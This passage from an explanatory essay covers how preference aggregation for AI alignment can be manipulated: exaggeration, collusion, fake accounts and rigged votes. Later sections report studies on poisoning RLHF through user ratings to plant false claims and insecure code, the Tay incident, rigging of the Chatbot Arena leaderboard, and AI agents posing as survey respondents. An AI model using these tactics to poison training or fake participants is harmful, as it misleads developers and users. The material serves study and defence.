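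Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten avoided some of this problem by using several kinds of behaviour. In October 2018, they asked a representative sample of 3,551 Americans about ten policies. They randomly assigned each person to answer with a Likert scale, a Likert scale plus a question about the issue's personal importance, or 100 voice credits. People could then choose to give part of a $100 lottery prize, if they won, to groups on either side of the gun and immigration debates. Four months later, the researchers invited some of them to write to senators about abortion and the minimum wage, and asked them to decide whether to reduce a gift to a stranger after learning about the stranger's political donations.

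Even the plain Likert scale did reasonably well, since people with strong opinions acted on them more than others did. Credits did better than the scale for donations, and the difference was statistically clear. On the later tasks, the slope relating answers to behaviour was at least twice as steep with credits as with the scale. Adding the question about personal importance made the slope at most 50% steeper, and the improvement wasn't statistically clear for any task. But fewer people did the later tasks, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the importance question worked as well as credits on those tasks.

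The steeper slopes also call for caution, because they compare people at opposite ends of each scale, and far fewer people reach the ends when extra votes use up many credits. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that the noise grew along with the signal. The credit-based method also lost more data, 10% against 4%, partly because more people gave up.

Voice credits predicted behaviour better than a simple rating scale, mainly by separating people whom the scale had grouped together as strong supporters or opponents. The benefit was greatest on heavily politicized issues, where many people pick the strongest answer out of party loyalty. Cavaillé and colleagues think a rating scale with a question about importance might be enough for less divisive subjects. Many decisions about a chatbot's tone are probably of this kind.

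Their study also provides some evidence about comparisons between people. On average, those who cast more votes on an issue gave more money, so a vote can't mean something completely different to each person. People with more at stake in an issue also tended to cast more votes on it. Nearly everyone supported equal pay on the Likert scale, but those who cast more votes for it were more likely to be women. These are averages over large groups, however, and individuals may still differ a lot. Donations also depend on how much money people can spare.

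Casella and Sanchez studied whether letting people express the strength of their preferences leads to better collective decisions. They recruited 647 Californians and used four propositions that campaigners had prepared for the November 2016 ballot, including one that would have required police to report undocumented immigrants. Participants said how they would vote and then divided 100 points according to how much each proposition mattered to them. Half then received a bonus vote to add to one proposition. The others used a simplified quadratic ballot, on which they could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each, or a single vote worth 2.

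Both ballots produced the same four winners as majority rule. To see what would happen with slightly different voters, the researchers drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each group. A minority won at least one proposition in about 35% of the elections with a bonus vote and about 30% of those with the quadratic ballot. The researchers measured welfare by adding the points on the winning sides. On a scale where tossing coins scores 0% and the best possible result scores 100%, the quadratic ballot averaged 98% and majority rule 94% in the same electorates. The bonus vote averaged 85%, against 71% for majority rule in its electorates. These differences weren't statistically significant. When the simulated voters behaved exactly as the participants had, welfare fell in 36% of the elections in which a minority won with the quadratic ballot, and in 28% of those in which a minority won with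 the bonus vote.

The way people voted seems to explain most of these losses. On the quadratic ballot, 40% of participants put everything on a single proposition, although by the researchers' calculations only 24% should have. In the immigration vote, participants cast most of their bonus votes against the proposition, while most of the points came from its supporters. Two measures of intensity from the same participants therefore gave opposite results on which side cared more, though this may have been chance, since few people were involved.

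Casella and Sanchez acknowledge that their points, like voice credits, measure intensity only relative to the other propositions on the ballot. They also tested a quadratic ballot, which gives everyone roughly the same sum of squared votes, against a measure that gives everyone the same sum of points. As the example with four questions showed, the two can favour different sides even when everybody votes perfectly. This hardly mattered for the Californians. When the researchers combined the two groups and simulated people who followed the theory, welfare fell in only 3% of the elections in which the quadratic ballot let a minority win. A company that used voice credits would have to check whether the choice of scale mattered, but it might find little difference on most questions.

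Better information about intensity may also fail to change what decision-makers do. Bassetti, Chen and Dias's *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?* reports a pilot in Brisbane that surveyed residents about local issues with either voice credits or a Likert scale and sent summaries to city councillors. The councillors' votes followed residents' views about equally closely in both cases, with slopes of 0.74 for credits and 0.71 for the scale. The pilot was so small that it could detect only a large difference, and councillors may have voted with their parties whichever summary they received.

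## What happens when people exaggerate

Participants in most of these studies had little to gain by lying, because their answers didn't affect any decision. When answers determine how an assistant behaves, anyone who wants a different result has a reason to exaggerate how much they care.

Suppose a company asks the hundred people Question X and lets each of them rate its importance from 1 to 3. If everyone is honest, "no" wins by 120 to 60. But each of the sixty who favor "yes" can write 3 instead of 1 without penalty. If they all do, "yes" wins by 180 to 120, the same outcome as an unweighted vote.

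Only 31 people need to exaggerate for "yes" to lead, 122 to 120. The forty on the "no" side can't exaggerate in return because they are already at the top of the scale. Exaggeration helps people with mild preferences most, since they can raise their ratings furthest. If only some people are willing to lie, ratings do worse than a headcount because they shift influence from honest people to dishonest ones.

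Quadratic voting discourages exaggeration by making each extra vote use up credits that the voter wants for other questions. Another approach is to choose a strategyproof rule, under which nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences, whatever everyone else reports. A majority vote between two options is one example. Most strategyproof rules ignore how strongly people feel, so the question is how much welfare is lost by using them.

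### Averages and medians

Suppose five people must agree on how blunt an assistant should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and their ideal settings are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The average is 5. If the person who wants 7 reports 10 instead, the average rises to 5.6, which she prefers. Without an upper limit, she could report 17 and get exactly 7.

The median, which is the middle report, stays at 5 whether she reports 7, 10 or 17. She can move it only by reporting a number below 5, which would move the setting further from what she wants. The same holds for people who want less than 5. The median is therefore strategyproof, provided each person likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal in either direction.

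The median also ignores intensity. If three people want a setting of 5 and two want 10, the median is 5. That is the best choice if everyone minds each step away from their ideal equally, because the total distance is 10 steps at 5 and more at any other setting. But if the two who want 10 mind each step twice as much, the median is still 5, even though the total loss is 20 units at 5 and only 15 at 10.

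A similar loss arises when people supply evidence rather than preferences. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers platforms that collect ratings over many rounds and give more weight to workers whose earlier ratings were accurate. Under one standard way of setting the weights, a worker with a strong private preference can gain more weight by exaggerating. Using the median removes this incentive, but it also prevents the platform from relying more on its best worker, so the average loss per round never falls to zero.

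Medians also cause problems when several settings depend on one another. If three people divide an assistant's training among three subjects, they might propose 60%, 30% and 10%, or 30%, 10% and 60%, or 10%, 60% and 30%. The median for each subject is 30%, which leaves a tenth of the training unassigned. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves more generally that when the answers to questions constrain one another, no rule for combining people's views can prevent manipulation while also accepting every possible set of views, always giving consistent answers, and treating all people alike and all questions alike.

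### The damage one labeller can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to RLHF. In its model, each labeller gives some features of an answer more weight than others. The training algorithm estimates these weights from her comparisons, then looks for the behaviour with the highest average value across labellers. A strategic labeller makes her comparisons as if her weights were different.

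Their simplest example has two labellers and two features, which we can call brevity and warmth. The first labeller cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both labellers are honest, A wins with a total value of 1 against 0.75. But the first labeller can pretend to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity. Her reported value for A then falls from 0.5 to 0, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5.

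Putting everyone on the same scale doesn't prevent this. If we shrink her numbers until their squares add up to the same total as the other labeller's, as voice credits would, B still wins by 0.53 to 0.50. Her lie works by changing which features she seems to care about, so her numbers don't need to be large.

A second example shows how much harm one person can do. Suppose ninety-nine of a hundred labellers each care a little about one feature, and an answer with that feature is worth about 1 unit to them in total. The hundredth labeller would gain 0.01 units from a different answer, which is worthless to everyone else. That answer also has a feature that nobody cares about. He pretends to care about this feature as much as the other ninety-nine together care about theirs, and his answer wins narrowly. He gains 0.01 units, and the others lose about 1 unit in total. An equal scale would stop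 this lie, because the lie relies on one person claiming as much intensity as ninety-nine.

### What a strategyproof method gives up

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof RLHF method will in the worst case achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, and a later extension to rules that involve chance. If there are three or more possible answers and people may have any preferences, a strategyproof rule must always follow one particular person, always choose between the same two answers, or use a lottery to choose among rules of these kinds.

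Suppose each of a hundred people has a favourite answer that is worth 1 unit to them and nothing to anyone else. There is also a compromise worth 0.99 units to each person, or 99 units in total. A rule that picks one person's favourite, whether that person is fixed in advance or drawn by lot, produces a total of only 1 unit.

To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the features can vary independently, so an assistant could be any mixture of brief and warm. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each labeller's weights separately, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins. If the estimates were perfect, nobody could gain by lying. With real data, an estimation error can occasionally let someone gain by lying, but the most anyone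 can gain shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons per labeller. This limit also requires each labeller's comparisons to cover the whole range of possible behaviour.

When features vary independently, the best behaviour maximises each feature with a positive weight and minimises each feature with a negative one. The sign of the median weight matches the majority's, so the method in effect takes a majority vote on each feature. If X and Y were two such features, the weights on X would be +1 for sixty people and −3 for forty. The median would be +1, so "yes" would win both questions, as in an ordinary ballot.

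Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the welfare loss disappears as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. Their proof assumes that the median of a large group is close to its average. This is reasonable when opinions are spread evenly around the middle, but it fails on X, where the average weight is −0.6 and the median is +1. The gap would remain even with a million people if they divided in the same way. The method therefore protects against exaggeration with little welfare loss in many cases, but the loss is not small when a minority cares much more than the majority.

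### Votes that record only a direction

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, avoid the impossibility result by treating a model's work as a long series of choices between two answers. A person's welfare is the average, over all these choices, of

(how much more she values the first answer than the second) × (the chance that the model gives the first answer − ½)

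A model that always tosses a coin therefore scores zero for everyone, and a negative score means a person would be better off with the coin.

They also assume that people value answers according to a fixed list of features, and that each person gives each feature her own weight. A model's impact, as they call it, is a list of numbers recording how far its choices favour each feature overall. This list captures all of the model's effects on people's welfare. Multiplying a person's weights by the matching numbers and adding up the results gives her welfare. This makes it much easier to compare ways of combining preferences, because each amounts to choosing one impact from those that some model could achieve.

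A rule is provably strategyproof if it records only which answer each person prefers on each query, and if a vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. On each query, a person controls only her own vote, and voting for the answer she prefers can't hurt her. Her total welfare is the sum of her welfare on each query, so voting honestly on all of them is best for her overall. She can't exaggerate how strongly she prefers an answer, because the ballot doesn't record it.

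Many rules meet these conditions, including a majority vote on each query and random dictatorship, which picks one person by lot and does what that person wants. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce this lottery to any desired accuracy by varying its answers so that each person's average welfare matches what the lottery would give them.

RLHF on pooled feedback is closely related. If the training queries resemble those the model will later face, each person gets the same average welfare from the trained model as from a procedure that picks a labeller at random for each query and copies that labeller's choice. A person's chance of being picked is her share of the labels on that query. The company sets these shares, perhaps without meaning to, when it decides whom to recruit and how much work to give them.

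If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, pooled feedback is therefore strategyproof in this model. But the result applies to an AI model that varies its answers in proportion to the labels, and developers often train harder, so that the AI model nearly always gives the highest-scoring answer. Labellers then still have no reason to lie when there are only two possible answers, but they may when there are three. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses earlier work showing that RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count, which ranks each answer by how often it wins comparisons, and that this can give labellers an incentive to misreport.

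People can in effect exaggerate a preference even when nobody is asked how strong it is. Suppose sixty people most want an assistant to answer a risky question with a warning, forty would rather it answered without one, and everybody likes refusal least. If each person compares all three pairs, the warning wins 160 comparisons, the plain answer 140 and refusal none. But if the forty pretend to prefer refusal to the warning, the warning drops to 120 wins and the plain answer comes first with 140. By ranking the warning last, the forty have in effect exaggerated their dislike of it.

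### How much welfare the lottery loses

In the running example, this lottery gives the same results as drawing a separate ballot at random for each question, which did worse than majority rule. The lottery loses 92% of the best outcome's gain over a coin toss.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the relative loss has no upper limit. The worst cases arise when a few people care intensely and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way. The lottery then usually picks what the majority weakly prefers, and the few lose a great deal.

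To see how often this happens, the researchers used real choices from four settings. The largest set of language model preferences came from the Community Alignment dataset and covered 2,387 annotators who had each made at least 20 judgements. The food-rescue data came from only 19 people connected with a charity that distributes donated food. The next table shows the average gap between the shares of people on the majority and minority sides, and how much of the best possible welfare the lottery lost.

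| Dataset | Choice | Average gap | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney Allocation | Which of two patients gets a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | Which of two model responses is better | 60 points | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Which of two recipients gets the food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Which group to save in a road accident | 41 points | 41.8% |

The losses were limited because none of the datasets had a small, passionate group facing a large, lukewarm one. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly agreed about which features counted in someone's favour but disagreed about how much. Annotators of model responses disagreed more about direction, but the average gap of 60 points corresponds to an 80–20 split, so the lottery still picked the more popular response most of the time.

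These figures don't isolate the welfare lost by ignoring intensity. If everyone cared equally and every choice split 80–20, the lottery would still lose 40% of the possible welfare, because it would give the less popular answer a fifth of the time. A majority vote on each query would avoid that loss and also be strategyproof. When choices were highly consistent, though, the lottery spread welfare more evenly across people than ordinary RLHF or the rule that maximized total welfare did.

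The researchers also had to infer how strongly each person felt from how consistently they chose, although people can choose consistently without caring much.

### When people waver

Real labellers don't always pick the answer they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, they choose less consistently when their preference is weaker, so pooled comparisons contain some information about intensity.

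If we treat the units in the running example as Bradley–Terry score gaps, each of the sixty chooses "yes" on X 73% of the time, and each of the forty chooses "no" 95% of the time. On average, "no" gets 54 of the hundred comparisons. So when people answer honestly but don't always choose the same option, the winner is the same as when we add up intensities.

Intensity is also easy to fake. One of the sixty who always chooses "yes" appears to care deeply, and if sixteen of them do this, "yes" takes the lead. If everyone consistently chooses the answer they prefer, the result returns to 60–40. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when labels are noisy in this way, any labeller can do better by exaggerating the strength of her preferences, however strong they already seem. Pooled feedback is strategyproof only when the comparisons carry no information about intensity.

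Even honest comparisons can miss a great deal. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average welfare a company can lose by relying on them. They put each person's value for an answer between 0 and 1 and use a number β (beta) for how reliably people choose what they prefer. With one comparison from each user, no training method can guarantee that the best achievable average welfare is less than

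(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

times what the trained model delivers, however many users take part.

If β is 1, someone with the strongest possible preference follows it 73% of the time, and the ratio is 1.08, so the loss is slight. If β is 5, that person follows it 99.3% of the time, and the ratio is 2.53. If β is 10, the ratio is 5. Greater consistency makes the worst case worse because people then follow a mild preference almost as reliably as a strong one.

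The proof uses a minority with intense preferences. Suppose β is 5 and 2.5% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The minority care a hundred times as much, but their choices deviate from 50–50 only about forty times as much. As a result, every pair of answers splits 50–50, and no amount of data can show that the special answer would produce about two and a half times as much welfare as any other.

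A method called Nash learning from human feedback matches this limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in comparisons across the population. RLHF can do much worse, especially when developers keep the trained model close to its starting behaviour, because its worst-case loss then grows exponentially with β.

Comparisons that omit the strength of preferences can give an intense minority too much influence as well as too little, as the example behind this last result shows. Nearly everyone loves answer C, mildly likes A and gets nothing from B, while a tiny group loves only B. The model almost never produces C and can't move far enough from its starting behaviour to change that, so the choice is effectively between A and B. Most comparisons involve C, however, and both A and B usually lose to it. B loses slightly less often because the tiny group consistently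 chooses it. RLHF therefore gives B the higher score, and the model learns to produce it, although almost everyone would prefer A.

Gölz and colleagues point out that public leaderboards fit the same formula to their votes. In theory, a top-ranked model could benefit its users much less on average than a lower-ranked one.

Part of this loss comes from giving everyone the same answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) designed a method for assistants that know which groups a user belongs to and can tailor their answers to them. It achieves the same worst-case limit for each group separately, even when groups overlap, and the loss nearly disappears for a group whose members share a favourite answer. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the best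 single mixture of coffees for the worst-served group would have been worth 1.28 times what the group got. The new method reduced this ratio to 1.08. For the forty, the method would address only their personal stake in X.

### Guaranteeing that nobody loses too much

A company could also protect minorities by setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximize total welfare while keeping every person above that floor. This is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it, so each person's weight depends on how much protection they need. In the Community Alignment data, the lottery, RLHF and the rule that maximized total welfare each left some annotators worse off than random answers would have. The floors prevented this, but raising them lowered average welfare.

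A floor can help the minority even when adding up intensities does not. If each of the sixty in the running example cared three units about X as well as Y, "yes" would have more total intensity on both questions, by 180 to 120 on X and 180 to 40 on Y. If "yes" won both, each of the forty would be two units worse off than with a coin toss. If the company set a floor by guaranteeing that nobody does worse than with a coin toss, the best it could do is keep "yes" on Y and allow "yes" on X only a third of the time. Each of the forty would then do as well as with a coin toss, and each of the sixty would do one unit better instead of three.

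Some floors withstand exaggeration better than others. The table shows what happens to a person's guarantee if she doubles all her numbers, under each of the four floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest and under a fixed limit in units.

| Guarantee for each person | Effect of doubling her numbers |
|---|---|
| No worse than random answers | None |
| No worse than the lottery over labellers | None |
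| No worse than random by more than, say, 5% of her own best possible gain | None |
| At least the highest level that everyone can reach | Can change |
| No worse than random by more than a fixed number of units | Becomes stricter |

The first three compare two amounts in the person's own units, so doubling both doesn't change the result. With a fixed limit of one unit, someone who doubles her numbers is protected against any real loss above half a unit.

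The fourth guarantee can reward people for understating how much they care. In the original running example, it leads to "no" on X and "yes" on Y, which leaves everyone one unit better off than the coin toss would. But if just one of the forty halves her numbers, she appears to be the worst off, and the company has to give her more. The chance of "yes" on Y then drops from 100% to 86%. Each of the forty gains 0.14 units, and each of the sixty loses 0.43.

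People can still benefit from inflating their numbers under the first three guarantees. Once the floors are met, the company maximizes the total of everyone's reported units, so people who report larger numbers shift the result in their favor.

Lying about priorities can be even more effective. In the earlier case, the sixty care three units about both questions, and the company guarantees that nobody does worse than the coin toss. If one of the forty falsely claims that Y matters to her as much as X, the company has to stop allowing "yes" on X altogether to keep her at the level of the coin toss. Each of the forty then gains a unit, and each of the sixty loses one. Wojtowicz and colleagues found a similar concentration in the Community Alignment data, where a small number of people with binding floors accounted for most of everyone else's losses.

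A company can reduce this risk by applying the floor to a group's average preferences instead of each member's. The same lie would then lower the share of "yes" on X only from 33.3% to 32.5%. But the company would have to decide who belongs to the group, and a member whose preferences differ from the average could still fall below the floor.

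## Repeated votes, coordinated groups and false identities

Strategyproof rules assume that each person votes once and acts alone. Suppose five people want an assistant's bluntness set at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The median is 5, and the person who wants 7 can't raise it by exaggerating. But if she reports 7 and opens four more accounts that each report 10, the median of the nine reports is 7, her preferred setting.

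People with one account each can also distort a median if they coordinate. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, studied a programme in which selected voters divide rewards among blockchain projects. If the calculation leaves out voters who give a project nothing, its opponents can pull the median down by each giving it a tiny amount. They can lower an average the same way. If twenty supporters give a project 100 tokens each and five opponents give almost nothing, the average falls from 100 to about 80.

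### What each tactic gains

Repeated voting matters most in pooled feedback. Suppose five of the forty opponents rate X ten times each and the other ninety-five people rate it once. Those five supply 50 of the 145 ratings, about a third, and "no" leads by 85 to 60. The score gap that RLHF would fit moves from 0.41 in favour of "yes" to 0.35 in favour of "no".

On a quadratic ballot, voting again uses up more of the same credits, so people gain nothing by repeating votes, but they can gain by coordinating. Suppose Maya cares only about question X and Leo only about question Y, and each has 100 credits. Alone, each casts 10 votes on their own question. If both put 50 credits on each question, they each cast 7.07 votes on each, so each question gets about 14 votes. Yu and colleagues prove that this even split is the best one for such a pair, and that it gives each person √2 times as many votes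 on the question they care about.

If g people each care about a different question, and everyone spends 100/g credits on each, every question gets

g × √(100/g) = 10√g

votes instead of 10. A hundred people could multiply their votes by ten this way. The gain comes from their different priorities. The forty can't use this trick on X, because they all put most of their credits there already.

In *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, the economist Robin Hanson worried that groups voting as a bloc would gain more under quadratic voting than under ordinary voting, because their advantage would keep growing with their size. He later added that trading votes within a group brings growing gains under ordinary voting too. A reader replied that Hanson had it backwards, because people gain more from spreading votes among themselves when the price of extra votes rises more steeply, and a limit of one vote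 per person is the extreme case. The arithmetic supports the reader, at least for trades like Maya and Leo's. If each had one vote per question and would otherwise skip the question they don't care about, a deal would double their votes instead of multiplying them by 1.41, as it does under quadratic voting.

How much a person gains from false identities depends on whether votes are bought with money or with voice credits. With money, ten votes cost $100 through one account but only $20 through five accounts that buy two votes each. Splitting n votes equally over k accounts costs k × (n/k)², or n²/k, so it divides the cost by k. Voice credits make the problem worse because every false account gets its own budget. A person with ten accounts has 1,000 credits and can cast 100 votes on X. In the running example, "no" won X by 380 to 190 with voice credits, so twenty false accounts would be enough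 to put "yes" ahead.

The next table shows how many times more votes each tactic brings to a person's favourite question, compared with acting alone and honestly. It assumes that people otherwise skip questions they don't care about.

| Tactic | One vote per question | Pooled feedback | 100 voice credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person submits ten times | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Ten people with different favourites support one another | 10 | 10 | 3.2 |
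| One person uses ten accounts | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Voice credits therefore hold up better than the alternatives against coordination, and no ballot in the table resists false identities.

### How big a plot has to be

Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, estimated how many conspirators it would take to spoil a large election in which people buy votes. When M people act together, each counts the benefit to all of them, so the group buys M times as many votes as its members would separately. In Weyl's example, California's 2008 vote on same-sex marriage, three to seven of the most extreme voters might be enough if nobody suspected a plot, as might one voter posing as one or two dozen people. If the public expected plots, other voters would buy more votes, and it would take about a thousand conspirators or hundreds of thousands of false identities.

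These are rough estimates, as Weyl acknowledges, and they apply poorly to voice credits because voters who already plan to spend all their credits can respond to a suspected plot on one issue only by giving up votes on another.

Conspirators also have to trust each other. If Maya promises to split her credits but secretly puts all 100 on X, while Leo keeps his word, X gets 17 votes and Y gets 7. A secret ballot that prevents voters from proving how they voted would make such deals risky. The LessWrong post *quadratic voting and collusion* argues that this probably wouldn't prevent them, because many people keep promises that nobody can check. But it adds that most people would trust only a limited number of others, which limits how far a deal can spread.

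Georgescu and colleagues point out that self-interested people will join a group only if they don't spend more credits by doing so. Someone who wants 8 votes on X spends 64 credits, and a friend who wants 2 spends 4. If each cast 5 votes instead, they would save 18 credits between them, but the friend would spend 25. She has no reason to agree unless she gets something in return, such as help on another question. If she wanted 8 votes on Y and the first person wanted 2, casting 5 votes each on both questions would save each of them 18 credits.

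They could also make up the difference with money. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) warns that quadratic voting can make bribery cheaper, although people whose votes count for more may demand larger bribes.

A natural response to false identities is to charge for each account. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, show why this doesn't work. They studied online organizations in which people vote with digital tokens and can hold them in as many accounts, or wallets, as they like. Suppose the number of votes is the square root of the tokens in a wallet, and opening and using each wallet costs c tokens. The best plan for someone with a tokens is to spend half of them on fees and leave c in each wallet. She can then open a/(2c) wallets with √c votes each, which gives her

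a/(2√c)

votes. If she doubles her tokens, she doubles her votes, so the square root no longer limits the influence of the rich. Higher fees reduce the total but leave it proportional to wealth.

When Bennett and colleagues replayed 50 real proposals under quadratic voting, an attacker who split tokens across many wallets could cast 1,172 to 4,039 times as many votes as someone who kept the same tokens in one wallet. In one organization, about $75,000 would have been enough to win a vote with $300 million at stake. An AI company that required a new phone number for every account would face the same problem, because someone with ten times the money could buy ten times as many numbers.

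### Changing a model through feedback

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned partly from its conversations, and a group of users set out to make it offensive. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, some of which repeated what users had told it to say, and Microsoft took it offline, blaming a coordinated attack by a subset of users. Tay's designers had not planned a vote on how it should behave, but the users who put the most effort into changing it had the most influence.

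Companies now usually collect feedback first and train on it later, which gives them time to check it. They may also expect their large number of users to dilute any one person's ratings. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested that expectation with a simulated attacker who could only write prompts and rate the answers, as any user can. They trained a small open model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker. In multiple-choice tests, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the form of the attack. A separate test, in which the attacker could write directly into the training data, produced higher figures of 97% and 93%.

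The attacks were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It mostly went back to its original answers about the invented animal and false financial news. Even when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 ratings, only 16% of the model's answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of solutions with just 200 hostile ratings. The effects were also smaller with direct preference optimization, and commercial systems may have safeguards that Hillel and colleagues couldn't test. The results show that one user's feedback can change a model for everyone, but not how easily someone could do this to ChatGPT.

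Diluting the hostile ratings gave surprisingly little protection. With 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ratings didn't cancel the hostile ones because the ordinary ratings were about other things. On X, sixty people rate in the opposite direction, but hardly anyone rates answers about an animal that doesn't exist. This fits the earlier result that a person's influence through pooled feedback depends on her share of the ratings for a particular query.

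A model may be easiest to manipulate on subjects that few people ask about. If only thirty users rate answers about a small religious sect, five hostile people can shape how the assistant describes the sect, even if the company collects millions of ratings on other subjects.

### Moving a model up a leaderboard

Public leaderboards have similar weaknesses. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard, and found that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking. Raising one model from fifth place to fourth took 322 votes, and raising it to first took 3,127. But the attacker would need to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast that many votes, because the model appeared in only a small share of the comparisons. Limits on how fast people can vote would make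 this much harder.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker could also raise a favoured model's rank by voting in comparisons that didn't include it. This works because the Bradley–Terry formula estimates all the scores together. With this method, a few hundred votes could be enough. In their most realistic simulation, with 25 models, their two main strategies raised a model by an average of five and three places respectively.

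In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues studied about 100,000 past votes on 55 models. Manipulating fewer than 2% of the votes was often enough to raise a model two or three places. Single strategies raised some models by 15 to 20 places, and a combination of two strategies raised one model by 45. The number of manipulated votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. On a leaderboard with five million votes, 2% would be 100,000 votes.

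All three teams worked with simulations or past data. In early 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the real leaderboard.

In one strategy that Fleisig and colleagues tested, people raise a model's ranking using only honest votes. They ask questions only in a language the model handles unusually well, then vote for whichever answer is better. This raised some models by up to 15 places. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by subject or language and giving each group equal weight. The same problem can affect feedback about values. If devout users rate only answers about religion, the ratings on that subject will reflect their views even if they never rate anything twice.

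### Inventing a public

The largest known case of false identities in a public consultation came in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on repealing net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. New York's attorney general found that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The Republic's *NY AG* reports that a broadband industry group spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 50 cents each. According to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, one college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million more.

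There were about four real comments for every eighteen fake ones, so the totals were useless as evidence of what the public wanted. They also didn't measure how strongly people felt, since the industry group's millions of comments showed only how much it was willing to spend.

Language models have made fake participants harder to recognize because they can give each one a different voice. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) found that models could express plausible opinions for whatever kind of person they were assigned to play. It therefore warns that ordinary attention and consistency checks may miss AI respondents in surveys. It suggests giving respondents hard problems, because the models it tested solved them in much the same way whichever person they were playing.

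Such tests may not work for long. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) notes that existing models could already pass psychological tests that other researchers proposed in 2024 to distinguish people from AI. Hard problems would also discourage many of the people a company wants to hear from.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports experiments on detecting AI-written survey answers, including those from AI agents that operate a web browser. It recommends giving clear instructions about AI use, asking participants whether they used it, tracking keystrokes, and adding open questions as attention checks. These measures make sense for academic surveys, where participants gain nothing from the results. People who want to change an assistant's behaviour have a stronger motive to cheat, and their false answers are likely to skew the results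 in one direction instead of just adding noise.

Using AI to write an answer also doesn't mean someone is using a false identity. A user who can't type may dictate a few notes and ask a chatbot to turn them into a comment. Keystroke tracking might flag her, although she is one person giving her own opinion. Writing style is a poor guide for a company trying to count how many people commented.

### One verified account per person

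*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), which proposed quadratic funding, calls identity checks the simplest and most clearly necessary answer to fraud. In the basic version, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If one person donates $100, the project gets $100, but if a hundred people donate $1 each, it gets $10,000. Someone with a hundred false accounts could therefore turn $100 into $10,000. The paper also recommends auditing small groups that attract unusually large sums and imposing heavy fines for fraud.

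Verification prevents the nineteen false accounts from changing the result on X, and it lets a company limit how often each person votes. It does nothing about trades like Maya and Leo's, or about real people a campaign has recruited.

An identity check can also shut people out. Some users have no official documents, and others would be in danger if their government learned what they had told a foreign company about religion or politics. If the check keeps out 21 of the sixty "yes" voters, "no" wins X by 40 to 39. Adding 21 false "no" accounts would do the same damage, giving "no" a lead of 61 to 60.

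A company therefore has to weigh the false accounts a check would remove against the real people it would exclude, and consider which views those people hold. In the FCC's case, a check that removed all 18 million fake comments and one in ten real ones would still have been a huge improvement. In a small consultation with few fake accounts, a strict check could do more harm than good.

Some of the harm from identity checks is avoidable. An outside organization could confirm that each account belongs to a different person without telling the company who that person is. A company could also accept several kinds of proof, so that people without a passport can still take part. Choosing participants at random from a reliable list of residents would keep out people who create accounts to volunteer. A lottery among a chatbot's user accounts would not, because someone with a hundred accounts would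 have a hundred chances of being selected.

### Limits on each person's influence

Once a company knows which ratings come from the same person, it can count only one rating per person on each question. The 85 to 60 result on X then returns to 60 to 40 in favour of "yes".

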